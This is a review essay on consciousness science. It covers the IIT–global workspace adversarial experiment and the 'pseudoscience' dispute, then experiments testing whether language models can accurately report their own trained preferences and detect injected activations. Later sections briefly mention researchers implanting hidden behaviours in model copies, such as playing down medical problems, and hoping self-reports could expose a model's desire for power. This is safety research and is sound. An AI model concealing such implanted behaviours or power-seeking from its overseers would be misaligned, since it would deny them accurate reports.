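The missing synchrony was the most direct challenge to IIT. Its supporters replied that only 12 electrodes sat in the early visual areas, compared with several hundred in the prefrontal cortex, and that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies. The shortage of electrodes does weaken the test. The missing bursts are harder for Dehaene's side to explain, because the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same images appeared. The consortium declined to name a winner.

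Every image was easy to see, so the team did not have to compare seen trials with unseen ones, the comparison in which the performance confound arises. But they did not measure awareness on each trial. They used a surprise memory test in a separate experiment to check that people were conscious of the images. Dehaene later questioned whether participants kept experiencing each image for as long as it was on the screen, although all parties had agreed to assume that they did.

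The results also bear on the prefrontal theories that Morales and Matthias Michel defended in 2020. Ferrante and colleagues think the missing information about identity and orientation challenges any higher-order theory on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience. This missing information does not challenge versions on which the prefrontal cortex only makes conscious the content held elsewhere.

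### The letter and the replies

The team had first presented preliminary results on 23 June 2023, to more than 600 people in a New York theatre. At the same event, Koch lost a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers 25 years earlier, that someone would by then have found a simple brain process that always accompanies a conscious experience. The journalist Per Snaprud, who was on stage that evening, recalls in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers* that the slides marked successful predictions in green and failed ones in red, and that IIT got the most green.

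Hakwan Lau, Morales's former collaborator, began drafting a protest, *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience*. The original's record on PsyArXiv, an online archive for psychology papers, names ten drafters, including Lau, Fleming, Frith, Michel and Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland also signed it, according to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023).

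Many of the objections came from people who did not accept IIT. Chalmers thought the theory had many problems but wrote that "pseudoscience" was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, another critic of the theory, called the label inflammatory in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. Wilson (2023) reported in *Theory of consciousness branded 'pseudoscience' by neuroscientists* that Johannes Fahrenfort and James Ladyman doubted the evidence for IIT but also rejected the word. Liad Mudrik, one of the leaders of the experiment, told Snaprud that the damage had already spread beyond IIT. A neurobiologist examining one of her doctoral students began by asking why they were discussing consciousness at all, since he had just heard it was pseudoscience.

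Lau said in 2024 that the group had voted to keep the word "pseudoscience" in a longer article. The article appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 as *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, by Klincewicz, Cheng, three other named authors and a group called IIT-Concerned. Its title and abstract called IIT "unscientific" and mentioned "pseudoscience" only as a label the theory had already received.

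Morales signed the 2023 letter but was not one of its ten drafters. In 2025 he was listed as a collaborator of IIT-Concerned, not as a named author. He has no known public statement of his own on IIT, so the detailed arguments are the group's.

The journal published two replies. *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2025) described the dispute as a clash between their approach, which starts from consciousness, and the dominant view that consciousness depends on the computations a system performs. They said that the attacks exposed a crisis in the dominant view. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) assessed the charge critically and tried to draw positive lessons for the field. Some researchers on opposite sides have kept working together. In October 2025, Axel Cleeremans, a collaborator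 of IIT-Concerned, published *Consciousness science*, a review of the field, with Mudrik and Seth.

### Claims in the press

Peters objected to news reports that called IIT "leading", "dominant" or "well-established", and criticized the team for presenting results to the public before outside researchers had reviewed them. Lau saw a wider problem in how the field is funded. Public agencies spend little on consciousness research, so researchers depend on private foundations, and he thinks publicity and personal connections decide where the money goes. Koch is chief scientist of one such foundation, Tiny Blue Dot.

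Whether the press exaggerated depends partly on what "leading" means. The philosopher Tim Bayne, who had criticized IIT himself, wrote in an article carried by Medical Xpress (2023) that it was undoubtedly a leading theory. Seth noted in Nautilus that nearly half of respondents to a survey at the field's main conference considered it definitely or probably promising. That makes IIT prominent, but not necessarily well supported. Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi who has also criticized IIT, went further and argued that the articles the letter cited had not exaggerated the theory's support.

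Chalmers later conceded that some reports had wrongly presented the theories as winners and losers, and that a quieter release might have been better. The complaint about how the results were released was therefore fair, but bad publicity is not evidence that a theory is pseudoscience.

### What the experiment could test

The signatories also said, correctly, that the experiment had not tested IIT's central claims. Nobody calculated Φ for a participant's brain. The experiment tested predictions by IIT's supporters about where in the cortex consciousness arises and how the neurons there behave. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly.

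*No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) proposes that a successful prediction supports only those parts of a theory that its failure would have counted against. If failing to find synchrony would have counted only against the proposed brain mechanism, then finding it supported only that mechanism. By this rule, the results shown in green boxes in New York gave no support to Φ.

The rule applies equally to global workspace theory, which the letter did not attack. Chis-Ciure points out that Dehaene considered IIT's mathematics untestable by the experiment but treated favourable results as confirming his own theory.

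IIT's defenders can fairly answer that they made risky predictions, agreed in advance what would count as failure, and saw one prediction fail in public, which is not how pseudoscience usually works. They can revise that prediction, for example by moving it to lower frequencies, but they will then need new data to support it. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, describe a further test of both theories in monkeys and mice. Animal studies could supply the single-neuron recordings that the human experiment lacked.

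### Whether anyone can test Φ

The 2025 article made the stronger claim that IIT's core is "untestable even in principle". Barrett and colleagues are more sympathetic to the theory, but they agree that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The formula requires the probability of each possible next state given only the present one. In the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier states, so the formula has no unique answer. Calculating Φ also requires searching every possible way of dividing the brain into parts, down to individual particles.

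Researchers use stand-ins for Φ instead. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. IIT inspired the measure, but the results arguably fit the global workspace theory just as well. Barrett and colleagues also object to calling such measures approximations of Φ, because nobody can say how far an approximation is from a quantity that is not well defined.

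These are problems with the present formula, and someone might repair it, but the unfolding argument would still apply. A system with feedback loops can have a counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs but only passes signals forward. Under IIT, the counterpart has a Φ of zero. If the original were a conscious person, the two would give identical reports, and no experiment based on reports could show that only one of them was conscious. Anyone who treats reports as the basic evidence, as Morales and Lau did in 2015, has reason to take the argument seriously.

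The best reply to the charge that IIT is untestable is to test it in people, whose reports we have some reason to trust, and then accept what it implies about systems we can't ask. Physicists accept what general relativity implies about the inside of a black hole for similar reasons. The rival view also makes an untested assumption, that systems which behave alike are equally conscious, and no report could confirm it. But the reply only works once researchers have tested Φ itself in people, which they can't yet do. The claim that IIT is untestable for now is easier to defend than the claim that it is untestable even in principle.

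The axioms also need support. Barrett and colleagues think that all of them are obvious from introspection except definiteness, which they consider a reasonable assumption. Morales's model of introspection gives some grounds for caution, because the axioms are meant to hold for every experience, including faint ones, which on his account people judge badly.

Two of the letter's drafters, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, have since broadened the complaint. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports that they argued in the journal *Neuron* in October 2026 that grand theories of consciousness, including the global workspace theory, have not proved their worth. Criticizing grand theories in general is more consistent than singling out IIT.

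### Coma patients, plants and AI

The letter warned that if the public came to see IIT as proven, this would affect the treatment of coma patients and debates about abortion, stem cells, laboratory-grown tissue and AI sentience. As Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times*, critics also pointed out that if every system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be slightly conscious.

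Barrett and colleagues accept that IIT implies all matter belongs to some conscious patch, but say that most patches have almost no content. They argue that every account of consciousness looks implausible when examined closely, including the standard one, in which experience somehow arises from wholly unconscious matter. This is a good answer to the charge of implausibility. IIT's ethical consequences are a reason to demand strong evidence before doctors or lawmakers rely on it, but they have no bearing on whether it is true or scientific.

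The worry about AI sentience is odd in one respect because IIT denies that AI running on conventional computers is conscious, however well it talks. If the theory is wrong, people who trust it are more likely to overlook a conscious program than to mistake an unconscious one for conscious.

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Tononi, Seth and the philosopher Ned Block concluded that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. Steve Fleming, one of the letter's drafters, objected to the sharp line the three drew between intelligence and consciousness. In *Unconscious by default*, Fleming (2026) argues that they define intelligence so broadly that any ability cognitive scientists can measure in an AI counts as intelligence. An AI's ability to describe its own workings would then count too, however accurate the descriptions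 were.

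## Testing whether language models can describe their own decisions, 2025–2026

Nobody can check a patient's report of a toothache against the pain itself, but researchers can get closer to doing so with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They can train a preference into the model, measure how strongly its choices follow that preference, and compare the result with the model's own description of it.

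Morales supervised and obtained funding for a project that tested whether language models can describe their own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues reported that two models could describe their preferences with moderate accuracy and that training improved their accuracy. Dillon Plunkett, then at Northeastern, conceived the project and ran the experiments. He designed them with Adam Morris of Princeton University and Keerthi Reddy, an independent researcher.

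In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first model did better, which suggests that it had information about itself that the second model lacked. But it could have done this by silently working out its answer and then describing it, which wouldn't reveal why it gave that answer. The method also failed on more complex tasks.

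In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, training them further on examples of risky economic choices that were never described as risky. The models still described themselves afterwards as risk-seeking. Plunkett and his colleagues adapted this method, but asked for numbers instead of a general tendency.

### What Macbeth wants from a flat

The team used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. They set up 100 imaginary agents, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differed on the same five features. For each feature, the researchers drew a random attribute weight between −100 and +100, which determined how much the feature counted for or against an option.

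Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, and the other three features make no difference. Each feature is scored from 0 to 1. Flat A scores 0.2 for light and 0.1 for ceiling height, while flat B scores 0.9 and 0.8.

Flat A: 80 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.1 = 12

Flat B: 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.8 = 40

Macbeth takes flat B, because the extra light more than makes up for the high ceiling that he dislikes.

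The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The examples showed which option the agent took but never mentioned the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for every agent, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. The estimated weights closely matched the intended ones, with a correlation of .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

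Finally, the researchers gave the models further choices, told them to report only how heavily they were weighting each feature, and averaged ten answers per agent. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the correlation between the stated weights and the weights in use was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

A correlation of .54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. Measurement error may explain some of the rest, since the five actual weights are themselves estimates from 50 choices. But correlation isn't affected by overall scale, so a model could state double the actual value of every weight and still have a correlation of 1.

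### Ruling out guesswork

A model could seem to know its own preferences just by saying what most people want. Choosing the weights at random guards against this, because Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. But the fine-tuning was not perfect, and some of the models' original common-sense preferences might have survived and made guessing easier. The team therefore asked the original models, which had not been fine-tuned, the same questions. The original models' answers barely correlated with the weights the fine-tuned models were using (.10 and −.01).

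A model could also infer its preferences from its earlier choices, as an observer would. The team prevented this by asking for every choice and every report in a separate context, so the model had no record of its earlier answers.

### Training on accurate reports

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time on examples of correct reports. They used the intended weights of 50 agents as the right answers and tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The models could not have memorized the answers to the test because they never saw the right answers for those agents.

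The third experiment used 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not instilled. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, had to rely on its own idea of what he would like. Training on the original agents' weights also made the models' reports about these choices more accurate.

| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, original model's answers | .10 | −.01 |
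| Instilled preferences, before report training | .54 | .50 |
| Instilled preferences, after report training | .74 | .75 |
| Other preferences, before report training | .46 | .40 |
| Other preferences, after report training | .71 | .70 |

The highest correlation researchers have found between people's stated and actual weights is about .80. The trained models came close, although they had the advantage of training on correct answers.

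The third experiment is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first two because these preferences were not random. If a model uses common sense to choose Valjean's cereal, it can also use common sense to guess the weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the set-up with Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). All but the smallest Qwen3 model reported their weights better than chance before any fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect that the models used common sense both to make the choices and to report the weights. It would help to know whether GPT-4o-mini, after the same training, could state GPT-4o's natural weights as well as GPT-4o can.

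Other researchers have made comparisons of this kind, with mixed results. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a team describes training the small model Qwen3-8B to predict its own behaviour and training Llama-3.1-8B on the same data. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues asked whether models can learn to describe their internal mechanisms in addition to their outputs. According to Atkinson and colleagues' summary, models needed much less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain other models.

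### What the team did not claim

Plunkett and colleagues call a report introspective if it is accurate and must come from access to the system's own internal operations. Their definition does not require consciousness. Someone who accepts integrated information theory could accept all the results and still deny that the computer running GPT-4o was conscious. Morales is not known to have commented publicly on machine consciousness in English or Spanish.

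The team also don't claim that GPT-4o introspects in their own, narrower sense. They call their questions "introspection prompts" because they told the models to introspect, but they say they are agnostic about whether the models did. They didn't test whether the training helps with tasks other than choosing between options with several features.

They did not use confidence ratings, which Morales and Lau had defended as a measure of awareness in people. A model can accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be correct from the answer alone, without any information about how it produced that answer.

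They hope that accurate self-reports will make AI systems safer, for instance by revealing that a desire for power is influencing a model's choices. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues pursued a similar aim in *Introspection Adapters*. They implanted behaviours in copies of a model, such as playing down medical problems, and then trained a small add-on to make the copies describe what they had learned.

### Causal bypassing

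Plunkett and colleagues raise another explanation that the controls do not rule out. Fine-tuning a model to choose flats with low ceilings may also teach it to describe Macbeth as someone who dislikes high ones. The description would then be accurate without any introspection, because the same training produced both the preference and the description.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this problem causal bypassing. To show that a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Causal bypassing occurs when the intervention also changes the report without going through the state. They compare this to someone who has read that people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. That person can correctly say that they think this way without ever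 noticing themselves doing it.

This matters if people are to rely on the reports. A stored description may fail in situations the training did not cover, while a report that depends on the process itself is more likely to stay accurate when the process changes. The same doubt applies to Betley's risk-seeking models, and to experiments where researchers put a hint in a prompt and check whether the model's report mentions using it.

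### Injected thoughts

Morris and Plunkett at first thought that one existing experiment effectively ruled out causal bypassing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published it in October 2025. A language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey found the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to Claude's activations. He then asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best settings, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of the result in open models.

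Injecting a pattern for capital letters seems unlikely to make a model report an injection unless the model has detected the change, because capital letters have nothing to do with injections. Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of detection, because the injection makes the model more likely to mention that concept anyway.

A commenter on their post pointed out that the "yes" could also be a bypass. If an injection makes a model more likely to talk about aardvarks, the model may claim to detect a thought because that lets it mention them. Morris and Plunkett added a note conceding that the experiment might not avoid this problem. Lindsey ran a quick follow-up in which the model could talk about a concept of its choice even after answering "no", and the results were similar.

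Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two open models much larger than most researchers use. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7%. Neither reported one in the control trials, which had no injection (30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

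The apples count against the commenter's explanation, because a model that said "yes" to bring up bread would presumably go on to mention bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. In another experiment, they made the injected word the model's earlier reply. This helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them notice the injection, which suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate.

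They also found a problem that signal detection theory would predict. An injection may make a model more inclined to say "yes", and control trials without an injection cannot reveal this. At many layers, Qwen agreed that another model had received an injection as often as it agreed that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where it did not, an injection led Qwen to agree 29% of the time that it could feel its hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen agreed with the original question even more often there, so an inclination to say "yes" does not seem to explain the whole effect.

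Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked what the models were detecting. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered "neither". The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual, whether in the text or in their activations.

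Singh and colleagues say that Plunkett's experiments have strong controls against inference from the prompt, but that the reports may still come from stored self-knowledge. They also set a stricter standard for introspection: a model must represent its own states as states. They would not count a program as introspecting if it simply printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, even though it would detect injections reliably. Morales's signal detection model of human introspection also relies on a threshold, so their standard may require more of machines than his model requires of people.

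Detecting an injection may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked which it was. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end of its basic training, the model reached 89.6%. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights, which suggests that an injection leaves an obvious trace. A model that learns to report this trace may still have no access to the reasons for its choices.

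### Whether choices and reports share a cause

In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues studied the same kind of decision as Macbeth's and looked inside the model for the cause of its reports. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters and tested it at two points in training. At the first point, the weights it used in its choices correlated with the intended weights at .82, but its reports correlated with the weights it used at only .25. At the second, these correlations were .92 and .83, although the researchers had not trained it to report anything.

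The model had mostly learned the preferences long before it could describe them. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, in which the model learns the preference and the report together. But fine-tuning might take longer to produce a stored description than a preference, so the delay doesn't rule out causal bypassing.

The researchers therefore tested whether the same parts of the network produced the choices and the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, called adapters, with each pair learning the choices of one new character. In each pair, one adapter was added to the early version of the model and the other to the late version. Both chose well, but only the one on the late version reported accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were.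 A similarity of 1 would mean that the components had the same relative importance in both tasks.

The average similarity was .34 for accurate adapters and .08 for inaccurate ones. In the accurate group, choosing and reporting both relied most heavily on layer 38 of the network's 64. In the inaccurate group, reporting also peaked at layer 38, but choosing peaked at layer 49. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference in a layer early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which had failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were markedly more accurate.

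They also switched off most of an adapter, keeping only the components that mattered most for one task, and tested it on the other task. Accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of their effect. This is better evidence than the similarity scores because it comes from changing the network and observing the result.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's report of its preferences can share a cause with its choices. The evidence applies to groups of adapters, because the two groups' scores overlap and a low score doesn't show that a particular report is ungrounded. In the main comparison, every accurate adapter was attached to the version of the model with more training, so it is hard to separate the effect of accuracy from that of training.

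A model's choice and its report could also share a stored fact as their cause. If the network contains something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and uses it both to choose a flat and to describe his tastes, the report depends on the preference that drives the choice. Atkinson and colleagues would call that introspection because the report is accurate and has the right cause, but Singh and colleagues would not, unless the model also represented the preference as one of its own states.
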